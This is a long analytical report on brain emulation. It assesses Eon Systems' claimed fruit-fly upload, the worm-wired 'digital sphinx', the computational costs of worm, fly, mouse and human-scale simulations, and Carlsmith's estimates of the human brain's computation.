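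Grooming is the easiest behaviour to follow. When virtual dust builds up on the fly, Eon's program activates the touch-sensitive neurons of the antennae in the brain model. Their activity spreads through the simulated wiring to aDN1, a neuron that carries commands from the brain to the nerve cord (a "descending neuron") and triggers grooming in living flies. The program passes aDN1's activity to a controller, separate software that can already sweep the forelegs over the antennae. The controller moves the legs, and the loop starts again.

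The other behaviours in the video work in much the same way.

| Behaviour | Sensation | Neurons the program reads | What carries out the movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grooming | virtual dust | aDN1 | grooming controller |
| Turning | taste | DNa01 and DNa02 | walking controller |
| Walking forward, slowing near food | taste | oDN1 | walking controller |
| Feeding | sugar on the legs or proboscis | MN9 | simulated proboscis |

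Eon chose by hand how strongly a given amount of dust activates the touch neurons and how sharply the fly turns when DNa02 fires faster. It calls these values "somewhat arbitrarily chosen". The 15-millisecond step also limits how much information the program gets from a neuron, because even one that fires 100 times a second produces only one or two spikes in that time. Eon says the step may be too slow for some behaviours.

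Vision hardly affects the fly's behaviour yet. Eon ran the visual model of Lappalainen and colleagues on the view from the fly's simulated eyes and fed the resulting activity into the matching neurons of the brain model, but the post calls this activity "decorative". In the brain model, neurons that detect an approaching object do activate descending neurons involved in escape, but Eon had not yet connected the descending neurons to the body.

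### A body that could already walk

The body is NeuroMechFly, which a team at the Swiss university EPFL built from an X-ray scan of a real fly. It has 87 independent joints. A physics program called MuJoCo calculates how the parts move when forces act on them and what happens when a foot touches the ground. The second version, published in 2024, added simulated sight and smell.

NeuroMechFly also came with walking controllers, software trained to imitate the leg movements of real flies. Eon used them with slight changes. The brain model therefore supplies only a forward speed and a direction, and the controllers determine which leg to lift, how far to bend a knee and how to keep six legs in step.

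Eon compares this to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair, but it also shows why the fly's smooth walking is poor evidence about its brain, since a car moves in much the same way whoever is driving.

In a real fly, short loops in the nerve cord do much of this work, but the FlyWire map covers only the brain and omits them. Eon's fly uses trained software in place of the leg loops. Feeding is a partial exception because the map includes MN9, a motor neuron involved in it.

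The connection between brain and body is also very narrow. A fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, but the behaviours in the video depend on only four types of them, plus MN9. Eon points out that real descending neurons work in groups and that some recruit many others, so the virtual fly almost certainly controls its body much more simply than a living one does.

### What the wiring contributed

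The brain model's output did determine which behaviour the virtual fly performed. The links from dust to aDN1 and from sugar to MN9 came from the wiring, not from rules written at Eon, and Shiu and colleagues had already tested both in experiments on living flies. A model this crude might have produced only noise, and it is impressive that it didn't. But most of the credit belongs to the 2024 study, which had already shown this without simulating a body.

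The video shows less than it seems to, because choosing between the behaviours was easy. A few lines of ordinary code could have switched the controllers to grooming when there was dust, eating when there was sugar and otherwise walking towards the stronger taste, and the result would probably have looked much the same. A stronger demonstration would have included a situation that a real fly handles correctly and such a program does not.

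Andregg also wrote that the uploaded fly had "91% behavior accuracy". The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026) could not work out what this meant. The figure almost certainly comes from the 2024 study, in which 91% of predictions agreed with experiments. If so, it describes a few reflexes in a brain model with no body. Nobody has published a comparable figure for how closely the virtual fly's movements match those of a real one.

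### The dispute over "uploaded"

One of the first to object was Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon who is president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and a co-author of the male fly connectome. He had told the company not to say it had uploaded a fly "unless you had damn good evidence", according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026). He later accused Eon of trying to "steal that future victory" from the scientists who will one day upload a fly. Anders Sandberg, another adviser, was more positive and expected to learn something from both the parts that worked and the parts that didn't.

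Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* makes the most useful technical criticism. The foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, argues that a body with a built-in controller for walking and balance can hide a brain model's mistakes, because the controller turns even a badly timed signal into a proper step. Carboncopies adds that the test environment may have been so simple that only one action made sense at each moment. It also points out that the glowing neurons in the video came from the visual model, while a different model selected the behaviours.

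Carboncopies describes the walking and grooming as "hard-coded", whereas Eon says its controllers learned by imitation. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to join the parts together. Eon's post is probably the best guide, and it describes hand-chosen links between the neurons and the controllers. In all three accounts, the leg movements did not come from the fly's wiring.

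Other scientists objected to how little Eon had published. Shahab Bakhtiari, who leads a neuroscience and AI laboratory at the University of Montreal, told The Verge that he would have expected a technical report detailed enough for others to reproduce the work. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard Medical School, wanted Eon to compare the virtual fly's behaviour with real data using clearly defined measures. He also noted that "the fly does not fly". The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon had released code for the brain model, which was already essentially public, but not for the new part, the model's connection to the body.

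Aran Nayebi, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, said the company was "not even close" to capturing the full brain, because its map lacked neurotransmitters and the strengths of connections. This is a little too harsh, since the model does use predicted neurotransmitters, and synapse counts in place of connection strengths. But these are rough substitutes for measurements, and Nayebi is right that the model falls well short of a copy of the brain.

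Eon's replies varied. When The Verge asked, Andregg stood by the claim and said his group thought the fly was conscious "in a limited sense". The video offers no evidence of consciousness. After hearing the experts' criticisms, he conceded that the fly was not a perfect replica and argued that there are different levels of uploading. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that it was fair to say this was not a full copy of a fly, and that he might prefer "digital twin" or "embodied model".

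From the start, the technical post was more careful than the announcement. It says the results do not prove that structure alone can reproduce everything a fly does, and that a wider range of behaviour will probably require learning and more recordings from living flies. It also lists hunger, arousal, hormones and recent experience among the things missing from the model.

Andregg's idea of levels is reasonable, since a model can reproduce some of an animal and not the rest. But by this standard, the 2024 brain model was already a partial upload before Eon gave it a body, and so were many ordinary neuroscience models. The Decoder reported in March that Eon planned to emulate a mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons, within two years. The fly video is weak support for that schedule, because the project did not solve the problem of driving a body from a brain's wiring.

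### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton, Abe, Hu and Tuthill, at the University of Washington, posted a preprint on the "digital sphinx", a virtual animal with a worm's wiring and a fly's body. Bingni Brunton's team had started the project in December 2025, and Brunton had seen several grant applications for similar virtual animals, so the paper was not only about Eon. But the video made the paper urgent, and Brunton worked on it during a flight to a conference.

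The team simulated the worm's 302 neurons with graded signals. They set each connection's strength from its number of synapses and its sign from the sending neuron's transmitter. They used a virtual fly body from Janelia, a different model from NeuroMechFly. HHMI Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes how an artificial network with no biological wiring had already made that body walk and fly.

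The body has 42 actuators, seven for each leg, which twist the joints. Its 148 sensors measure the angles of the legs and body and how fast those angles change. The team had to connect these to the brain of a worm, which has no legs.

| Part of the sphinx | Size | Did the team train it? |
|---|---|---|
| Link from the fly's sensors to the worm's sensory neurons | 148 signals to 82 neurons | No, the weights were random |
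| Worm's nervous system | 302 neurons | No, the weights came from the connectome |
| Link from the worm's motor neurons to the fly's legs | 140 neurons to 42 actuators | Yes |

Each of the worm's sensory neurons received a random mixture of readings from the fly's body, regardless of whether that neuron detects touch, smell or something else in a real worm. An artificial network called the motor decoder compressed the activity of the worm's motor neurons into 16 numbers, then turned those into 42 commands for the fly's legs.

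The team trained the decoder by reinforcement learning. The program tried out commands, scored them on how closely the joints followed the recorded movements of real walking flies, and adjusted the decoder to raise the score. After training, the virtual fly walked with realistic joint angles and good coordination between its legs. The walking is clearly lifelike, though the paper supports this with a video and example traces rather than an overall measure of error.

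### Why it could walk

The sphinx is less mysterious given what the decoder needs. Knowing where all the legs are and how they are moving helps enormously in deciding how to move a leg next, and the sensors measure exactly that. The random link and the worm's wiring scramble this information but evidently preserve enough of it for the decoder to use. The fly's stepping drove the strong rhythms in the simulated worm neurons, and the stepping in turn depended on the decoder.

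In a related method called reservoir computing, engineers send a signal into a fixed network and train only the part that reads the network's activity. The fixed network doesn't have to be designed for the task, as long as its responses are varied enough. Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues argue that the worm's connectome served as this kind of fixed network, and that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well.

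That last claim is plausible, but the paper reports no experiment with a random network. It also reports none in which the decoder receives the sensor readings directly, without the worm brain in between, which would show whether the decoder needed a nervous system at all. The main argument doesn't depend on these controls. Because a worm's wiring isn't a fly's, the walking is enough to show that a body can move like a fly without anything like a fly's nervous system controlling it.

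It is less clear how far this undermines Eon's fly. Eon says it did not train a decoder on the brain model's activity, so its method differs from the sphinx's. But both have the same weakness, because a component between the brain and the legs can produce lifelike walking from inputs that contain little information about how to walk. Eon's fly arguably depended even less on its brain model, since the walking controller needed only a speed and a direction. Srinivas Turaga of Janelia told The Transmitter that any random network attached to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly.

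### What the reviewers thought

The journal eLife published the sphinx paper in August 2026, unrevised, alongside three public reviews. Its editors called the work valuable and the evidence for the basic claim solid, but wanted more analysis and a better description of the methods. The reviewers agreed that the paper was a memorable warning about judging a brain model by its behaviour.

One reviewer thought the paper was right to challenge Eon but was not rigorous enough itself. The reviewer said it described its method too briefly and should actually have tried a random network, a shuffled connectome and other simple systems in place of the worm. The reviewer also suspected that copying a short stretch of movement might be easy, in which case even a model built entirely from biological data would deserve little credit for it. The same problem affects many respectable academic models whose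 builders fit large numbers of parameters to behaviour, and the reviewer felt the paper had not criticised those models enough.

Two reviewers also suggested that, because worms crawl and flies walk rhythmically, the decoder might have found and used a genuine rhythm in the worm's circuits. One of them questioned whether the model was really meaningless. The random sensory wiring makes it hard to believe that the worm's circuits were working as they do in a worm, but a shuffled connectome would test this directly. The reviewers' doubts also suggest that the lesson is limited, because many different networks can produce a rhythm and walking may therefore be unusually easy to fake. The worm's wiring might do much worse if the fly had to navigate by sight.

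In 2025 some of the same researchers had studied walking in a more informative way. Sarah Pugliese, Brunton, Tuthill and others used connectome simulations to identify a fly circuit that could generate the walking rhythm. In these simulations the rhythm comes from the wiring rather than from an attached controller, and biologists can look for the same circuit in living flies.

### Flies that play video games

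Eon had blamed part of its fly's simplicity on the limits of the FlyWire map. The male map, released in September 2026, overcame much of that limitation by including the nerve cord. TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026) reported that within days developers were using the new map to play the shooting game Doom. Others connected it to Minecraft, a robot and the rhythm game Beat Saber.

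Mineault looked for the code behind these demonstrations and found that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly's creator said it had trained too heavily on one song and could not play others, because it made little use of what it saw. Other projects put a flexible trained network on top of the connectome, as the sphinx did, or changed the connectome's weights during training. Mineault enjoyed the stunts but thought running a full loop through an intact connectome was still a research problem.

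A better map did not immediately produce a better emulation. The nerve cord map supplies the missing wiring between the descending neurons and the motor neurons, but modellers still have to find the strengths of those connections and work out how each motor neuron's firing moves a joint. Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues note that thousands of the fly's sensory and motor neurons still need to be identified accurately, and that the virtual bodies have unrealistic muscles, sensors and skeletons. Modellers can fill these gaps by training the model, but training can also hide mistakes elsewhere in it.

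### Tests that a puppet would fail

One of the eLife reviewers asked how the sphinx's builders could have discovered that it was meaningless if they hadn't known from the start. If they had used a fly's connectome and connected the sensors properly, the walking might have looked no better, and many people would have taken the result as a success.

The easiest test is to change the brain and keep everything else the same. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggests asking whether a randomly connected network could produce the same behaviour. If it can, the behaviour is not evidence that the particular wiring matters. A fair comparison requires keeping the number of connections per neuron the same, as with the scrambled worm wiring, and retraining any trained parts for each network.

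Silencing neurons is a more demanding test, because the model has to fail in the same way as the animal. Shiu and colleagues did this for feeding, with good results. In a model with a body, experimenters have to choose the neurons carefully. Silencing aDN1 in Eon's fly is bound to prevent grooming, because the program uses aDN1's activity to start the grooming controller. It would be far more informative to silence neurons several steps earlier in the circuit, predict how the fly's path or timing will change, and then silence the same neurons in living flies.

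Testing Eon's fly in new situations would show whether the model had merely learned one routine. The fly meets dust and food one at a time, so an experimenter could present them together, add a bitter taste to the food, or make a shadow loom while the fly is eating. The model's behavior would have to be compared with that of real flies, because it isn't obvious whether a dusty fly should clean itself or eat first. The choice should also depend on hunger, which Eon's brain model doesn't include.

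The test that matters most for an AI forecast is whether a virtual fly can cope with unfamiliar conditions as well as a real one, without a ready-made walking controller. If it could, its computer would clearly be powerful enough to do what a fly's brain does, even if many of the simulated neurons fired at the wrong times. Uploading a particular animal or person would require the simulated neurons to match the real ones much more closely.

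The Carboncopies Foundation therefore wants modellers to compare the activity inside the model with recordings from living flies, both active and at rest. Real neurons vary from one trial to the next, so a fairer standard than an exact match is that the model should differ from a fly no more than two flies differ from each other. As with BAAIWorm, the recordings must be ones that the modellers did not use for fitting. Eon's brain model would fail the resting half of this test, because all of its neurons are silent until something excites them.

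The last item on Carboncopies' list is whether an upload has the memories of an individual animal. Kaufman proposed to test this by training two groups of worms in opposite ways. Eon's fly could not pass such a test because its connections never change and it cannot form long-term memories, as Andregg acknowledged in the original announcement. Its wiring comes from one particular fly, but the model gives every synapse the same strength, so anything that fly had learned would survive only if the learning had changed the number of synapses. Eon says it is drafting a framework for describing how faithful an emulation is, and Carboncopies says it is preparing a Brain Emulation Challenge to test the methods.

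## What the models cost to run and what limited them

A single modern graphics chip has enough arithmetic power to run the neurons in any of the worm and fly models, including Eon's. So a lack of hardware can't explain why the models reproduce so little of what the animals do. Hardware does limit simulations of mouse and human brains, mostly because of memory and the links between chips.

| Model | Neurons | Level of detail | Free parameters | Hardware and running time | Behaviour reproduced | Main omission |
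|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWorm | 302 | one compartment, 4 ion channels | most channel and synapse values, borrowed or assumed | one chip, 3 × 10⁸ FLOP/s; a standard run covers 15 milliseconds | forward crawling, with the rhythm supplied | sensory feedback |
| BAAIWorm | 136 | many compartments, 14 types of ion channel | connection strengths and most cells' channel properties | one chip, under 10¹² FLOP/s; the body runs in real time | zigzagging towards food | more than half of the neurons |
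| Shiu and colleagues | 127,400 | point neurons | 1 | one chip, 5 × 10⁹ FLOP/s; each run covers one second | parts of feeding and grooming, without a body | neuromodulation and resting activity |
| Lappalainen and colleagues | 45,669 | point neurons with graded signals | 734 | one chip, 2 × 10⁹ FLOP/s | motion detection | the rest of the brain |
| Eon Systems | as Shiu and colleagues | point neurons | 1, plus hand-chosen links to the body | as Shiu and colleagues, plus the body | walking, grooming and feeding, with ready-made controllers | the nerve cord |

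The FLOP/s figures are rough estimates for the neurons alone. BAAIWorm has about a thousandth as many neurons as the fly brain model but may need more computation, because it divides each neuron into many pieces.

### The arithmetic

The cost of a model neuron depends on how much of the cell it represents. Zanichelli and colleagues give 4 to 40 FLOP per simulated millisecond for a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the kind in the fly feeding model. A Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, which tracks the opening and closing of ion channels, takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand. In a multicompartment neuron, each compartment costs about as much as a whole Hodgkin–Huxley neuron. The total is therefore

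FLOP/s = neurons × compartments per neuron × FLOP per millisecond × 1,000

BAAIWorm's compartments are less than two thousandths of a millimetre long, so a fibre running the worm's full length of about a millimetre would have at least 500. Most of the worm's neurons are shorter, so assuming 500 compartments for every neuron probably overstates the computation needed. For comparison, the $10,000 graphics processor in Carlsmith's 2020 report performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

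| Simulation | Calculation | FLOP/s | Share of one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, one compartment per neuron | 302 × 1 × 1,000 × 1,000 | 3 × 10⁸ | 0.0003% |
| Worm, 500 compartments | 302 × 500 × 1,000 × 1,000 | 1.5 × 10¹¹ | 0.15% |
| Fly, point neurons | 130,000 × 1 × 40 × 1,000 | 5 × 10⁹ | 0.005% |
| Fly, 5 detailed compartments | 130,000 × 5 × 1,000 × 1,000 | 6.5 × 10¹¹ | 0.65% |

Synapses can take more compute to simulate than neurons. A program that updates all 54.5 million synapses in the FlyWire map every 0.1 milliseconds, using 10 FLOP for each update, needs about 5 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or 5% of the chip's capacity. If the average neuron fires ten times a second, updating a synapse only when a spike arrives reduces this a thousandfold.

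Memory isn't a problem at this scale either. Schons allows 1 to 100 kilobytes for a simple model neuron, which comes to at most 30 megabytes for the worm and 14 gigabytes for the fly. The largest graphics chips in 2025 had 288 gigabytes of memory.

These estimates assume that a model at one of these levels of detail would be good enough. Simulating every atom would be infeasible even for a worm, because the best hardware can simulate the atoms of a single ion channel for only a few microseconds. But nobody has tried to simulate a worm that way, and OpenWorm keeps its neurons simple because it lacks measurements, not computing power.

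### Bodies and fitting

In OpenWorm, simulating the worm's body and the fluid around it almost certainly takes more computation than simulating its nervous system. Suppose each of the 100,000 particles that make up the body and fluid interacts with 30 neighbours, and each interaction takes 10 FLOP. One time step then takes 3 × 10⁷ FLOP for the particles, compared with about 3 × 10⁴ for 302 single-compartment neurons. BAAIWorm's simpler body and fluid models avoid much of this computation and run in real time, at 30 frames a second.

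Fitting a model can cost far more than running it, because the program has to run the model again after each adjustment. Zanichelli and colleagues did not estimate these costs, which vary too much between models, but a rough calculation is possible for the fly's visual system. Suppose the model takes 100 time steps per simulated second and spends 2 FLOP on each of its 1.5 million connections. One simulated second then costs 3 × 10⁸ FLOP. A training pass costs about three times as much, since the program also works backwards from the error to find out how to change each parameter. If each of the 50 versions needed 100,000 one-second passes, the total would be

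3 × 10⁸ × 3 × 100,000 × 50 = 4.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP

That is 15 million times the computation needed to simulate one second, but the chip could do it in 45 seconds at full speed. Even if the task actually required a thousand times more computation, the chip would take about half a day.

The compute needed to fit a model weakens the argument that computers were already good enough in 1986. Schons's estimate that a 1980s chip could run 2,000 simple neurons covers only running a finished model. Fitting BAAIWorm's 136 neurons, with 500 compartments each, would take about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for the same 100,000 passes. A computer doing a million operations a second, typical for AI research at the time, would have needed more than 600 years. Even with perfect recordings, nobody in 1986 could have fitted a worm model this detailed. A modern chip could do the same work in minutes at full speed, or in a few days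 if it ran a thousand times less efficiently.

### Is data the bottleneck?

The project's short summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), concludes that the main barrier to better models is a shortage of good experimental data, "not hardware or algorithms". Some of the people behind this conclusion build brain models and would benefit if funders paid for more brain data. Philip Shiu, one of the full report's five authors, built the fly feeding model and owns shares in Eon Systems. Another, Anton Arkhipov, helps lead the largest detailed simulation of a mouse's cortex. For worms and flies, though, anyone can confirm with a few multiplications that hardware is not the main barrier.

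The ability to collect brain data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s, according to the summary. Over the past twenty years, the peak speed of computer hardware has tripled every two years, or 243-fold per decade. Worm models have not improved enormously in that time, although they should have if computation had been the main limit.

Mapping has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that White's map of the worm cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, or $5 million for the whole nervous system. Recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. A map of the fly's 139,255 neurons would have cost $2.3 billion at the old price and would cost $14 million at the new one. Much of the saving came from software that traces neurons through the images. In an early project on the fly brain, people spent 11.2 hours reconstructing each neuron, and FlyWire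 later reduced the human work to 19 minutes. Better computers helped people simulate the fly, mainly by making the map affordable.

Recording has improved more slowly. No laboratory has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once while telling them apart. Schons puts the record for the worm at about half its neurons when held still and less than a third when moving freely. A crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and its body bends into shapes that tracking software can't follow. In the fly, air-filled breathing tubes scatter the light used for imaging. One team removed some of these tubes and part of the fly's outer shell, but still captured only 1.8 images of the brain per second, far too slow to see individual spikes.

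Schons uses these difficulties to answer critics who treat the lack of a working worm as evidence against brain emulation in general. Some of the difficulties are peculiar to worms, and larval zebrafish are easier to film, but light scattering in large brains is a worse problem. In a mouse, it prevents microscopes from picking out single cells below the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres of the brain. Modellers would have to work out what the deeper neurons do from their structure and molecules. There is some evidence that this can work, since one experiment cited by Zanichelli and colleagues found that the size of a synapse in mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength.

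Data on both the neural activity and the wiring of the same animal are rare and expensive. Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish and then imaged the same fish's brain with an electron microscope. Schons estimates that the work has cost more than $10 million since 2019.

The claim that algorithms aren't a barrier is less convincing, because the Princeton laboratory's second model of the worm did much better than its first with the same recordings. Better equations can evidently make up for some missing data, but a modeller with few recordings can't easily tell whether the equations or the parameters are wrong.

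One way to find out whether missing data is the main obstacle would be to pay for its collection. The summary puts the cost of emulating a brain with fewer than a million neurons in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. In May 2026 the Allen Institute estimated three to eight years for the fruit fly and the larval zebrafish. If a project on that scale collected the recordings and the model still failed, that explanation would look much less likely.

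### Simulating a mouse's cortex

Hardware does limit simulations of mammal brains. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple simulation of the mouse brain's 70 million neurons needs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. One top graphics chip can do the arithmetic, but holding the model in memory takes four to seven. Schons estimates the same amount of memory but 50 to 100 times as much arithmetic, and suggests about 20 chips for a mouse and 20,000 for a human. Even simple models can apparently differ greatly in how much arithmetic they need.

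In November 2025, a Japanese and American team presented a far more detailed simulation of the mouse's cortex, the outer part of the brain. According to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025), the simulation has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. It ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. Arkhipov told GeekWire that each neuron has hundreds of compartments, and that Fugaku took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity.

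The simulation reproduces much less of what a cortex does than its size suggests. A video in the Allen Institute's *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* shows the cortex at rest, with neurons firing and voltages changing along their branches. The model does not learn. Arkhipov said it also lacks neuromodulators and a detailed representation of what the mouse senses. He added that being able to run a model does not make it complete or accurate. Nobody has mapped every synapse in a mouse's cortex, so the team built the wiring from atlases of cell types and connections. The model represents each neuron in far more detail than the fly feeding model does, but its wiring is much less certain.

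The Fugaku simulation can also be used to check the textbook estimates. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report in *CerebroSim* that it ran at about 7.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, less than 2% of the machine's maximum. If that figure and the 32 seconds describe the same run, and each neuron has 300 compartments, the simulation used roughly 87,000 FLOP per compartment per simulated millisecond. This is nearly a hundred times the 1,000 assumed above, although it includes the synapses. At this rate, the worm with 500 compartments per neuron would need 1.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s and the fly with five would need 5.6 × 10¹³. Both figures are below the chip's 10¹⁴, but the fly would probably run slower than real time because chips rarely reach their full speed.

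### Simulations the size of a human brain

The largest simulation is CerebroSim, which Feng and colleagues described in September 2026. It has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as a human brain, and runs on 18,432 nodes (separate computers) of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. It sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 1% of the nodes' combined peak of about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

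Much of the rest is wasted because neurons send many small messages to scattered places. The average message in CerebroSim is 357 bytes, but the links between nodes work efficiently only with messages of several kilobytes. Messages this small would use about 4% of the links' capacity if sent one at a time. The program therefore bundles messages going the same way. It also uses the natural delay between a spike and its arrival to send some messages early, while the processors do other work.

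The largest simulations in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) used 1,024 graphics chips, which at the paper's standard setting means about 230 million neurons. To estimate what larger networks would need, the researchers had a few chips build their own share of the network without running it. The paper presents a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections as a projection, but Futurism's *Computer Brain* reported that the team had demonstrated one on JUPITER, a European supercomputer that was not the machine used for the largest simulations.

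| Project | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Basis of the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan University, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 graphics chips | brain scans |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | almost 10 million | 26 billion | Fugaku | atlases of cells and connections |
| JUPITER, 2025 (projected) | 20 billion | 100 trillion | JUPITER | random connections |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 LineShine nodes | brain scans |

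Of the simulations with 86 billion neurons, the one from Fudan University has the clearest comparison with a real brain. Its builders scanned a team member's brain and adjusted the model until its simulated scans resembled the real ones. The correlation with the real scans was above 0.98 in the regions that received input and 0.75 across the cortex. These correlations partly reflect that adjustment, as BAAIWorm's correlation matrix did. The model's activity also predicted how people rated emotional images, with a correlation of 0.655. But a brain scan averages over huge numbers of neurons, so a model can match it while most of its individual neurons behave wrongly. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time and covered about five minutes of brain activity.

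Golosio and colleagues' JUPITER projection is for a test network with random connections. Running such a network can show that the software works, but not how a particular brain works. Markus Diesmann, one of the researchers, hopes that size itself will bring more, telling New Scientist that large networks "can do qualitatively different things than small ones". This may be true of some networks, but the worm and fly results give little reason to expect that size alone will make a network with the wrong connections behave like a brain.

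### Why faster chips don't solve the problem

Memory and the links between chips have improved much more slowly than arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak arithmetic speed has tripled every two years, while the speed of reading and writing memory has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the speed of links between chips by 1.4. Over a decade, these rates compound to factors of about 243, 10 and 5. A forecaster who looks only at FLOP/s per dollar will therefore expect practical mammal simulations much too soon.

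*Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of a small patch of cortex that runs 22.7 times faster than real time on chips that keep their memory next to the processors. Speed is especially useful for studying learning, which can take days or weeks in an animal. But the patch is tiny compared with a whole brain, and a larger network has to be spread over more chips, which must send more messages to each other.

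CerebroSim can save memory by regenerating synapses from a formula when it needs them, instead of storing them all. This works only because the modellers generated the connections themselves, rather than taking them from a real wiring diagram. Synapses measured in a real brain, or changed by learning, would have to be stored individually. The LineShine nodes' fastest memory has room for only about 12 bytes per synapse, so the memory problem would get worse if neuroscientists mapped a human brain.

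## What worms and flies imply for estimates of the human brain's computation

CerebroSim is the size of a human brain but can't hold a conversation, so its speed is poor evidence about how much computation a person's abilities require. Forecasters have instead relied on estimates built from counts and rates, especially Carlsmith's from 2020. Worms and flies allow a partial check on these estimates, because for both animals we can plug in the actual counts and compare the result with working models.

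### Carlsmith's range, factor by factor

Carlsmith multiplies the same three quantities as Kurzweil: the number of synapses (S), the signals each synapse carries per second (r), and the FLOP used per signal (f). A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, so S is between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵.

Carlsmith bases his estimate of r, the average firing rate, mostly on energy use. Spikes use a lot of energy, and a 2003 calculation by Peter Lennie put the average in the cortex at 0.16 per neuron per second. When Lennie deliberately underestimated the energy a spike uses, the figure rose to 0.94. An average of 1.8 would require more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Rates recorded in living brains mostly fall between 0.01 and 10, but they may be too high on average because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, over 90% of the neurons in a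 cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent. Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1, far below the 100 that several earlier estimates assumed.

The figures for f range from one FLOP, as in the simplest model neuron, to 100. The upper figure covers the 40 FLOP that the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows for the way a signal's effect changes over about 20 milliseconds, and leaves room for anything else the simple model leaves out.

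| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Signals per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per signal | 1 | 100 |
| FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

Each neuron also has to turn its inputs into a decision about whether to fire. The cost depends on the model:

| Model of the neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|
| simple threshold function, every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10¹³ |
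| Izhikevich's simplified spiking neuron, every millisecond | 13,000 | about 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley neuron with one compartment, every 0.1 milliseconds | 1.2 million | about 10¹⁷ |
| seven-layer artificial network | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10²¹ |

Carlsmith includes the first three in his estimate and treats the fourth, which comes from a 2020 study by Beniaguev and colleagues, as a warning that the true figure might be much higher. Neurons account for as much computation as synapses, despite being thousands of times fewer, because he counts them more often. He counts a synapse only when a signal arrives, at most about once a second, but counts a neuron at every time step, up to 10,000 times a second.

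Learning requires additional computation. Under the classic rule, a synapse changes according to the activity of the neurons on either side, which takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Learning by gradient descent, the usual method for artificial networks, would about double the computation needed to run the brain. A more elaborate model, with several variables per synapse that change at different speeds, might multiply it by as much as 30. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per signal for learning, but thinks the figure could be below one because many of the changes happen slowly.

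Carlsmith's estimate adds no computation for neuropeptides, gap junctions or glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. His case for leaving out peptides is fairly good, since a neuron may have to fire several hundred times to release one packet. His case for leaving out glia is also fairly good, since a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron. Gap junctions are harder to leave out because a program may have to update them at every time step. With steps of one millisecond, they would then take as much computation as the chemical synapses unless they were about a thousand times rarer. Carlsmith omits them mainly because neuroscientists regard their role as minor. The worm has roughly one gap junction for every eight chemical synapses, so an estimate for the worm could not omit them.

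The ranges for synapses, neurons and learning are all roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but they don't independently confirm each other. Carlsmith started with one FLOP per signal and then checked that allowing 10 to 100 times more would cover the complications he knew about.

### What the estimate claims

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do any cognitive task the human brain can do, given the right software, which he warns may be very hard to create. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. These estimates leave room for a sizeable chance that the requirement falls between the two figures, which differ by a factor of a million. The probabilities are his own judgments, formed after talking to more than 30 experts, and he notes that he is not a neuroscientist.

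The upper figure is based partly on physics. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. A brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for about 10²² erasures per second if it were perfectly efficient. If computation in the brain requires erasing bits, the brain can't do much more computation than that. Larson, the co-founder of OpenWorm, was not persuaded, because some processes in the brain might compute without erasing anything.

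In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) estimates how much computation would be enough to match the human brain, and compares this to planning a brick bridge by studying an old one. If the old bridge is brick, the number of bricks in it is enough, but a better design might need far fewer. If it is steel, it has no brick "equivalent" until somebody explains what the comparison is for. A brain is more like the steel bridge, since it doesn't add and multiply stored numbers.

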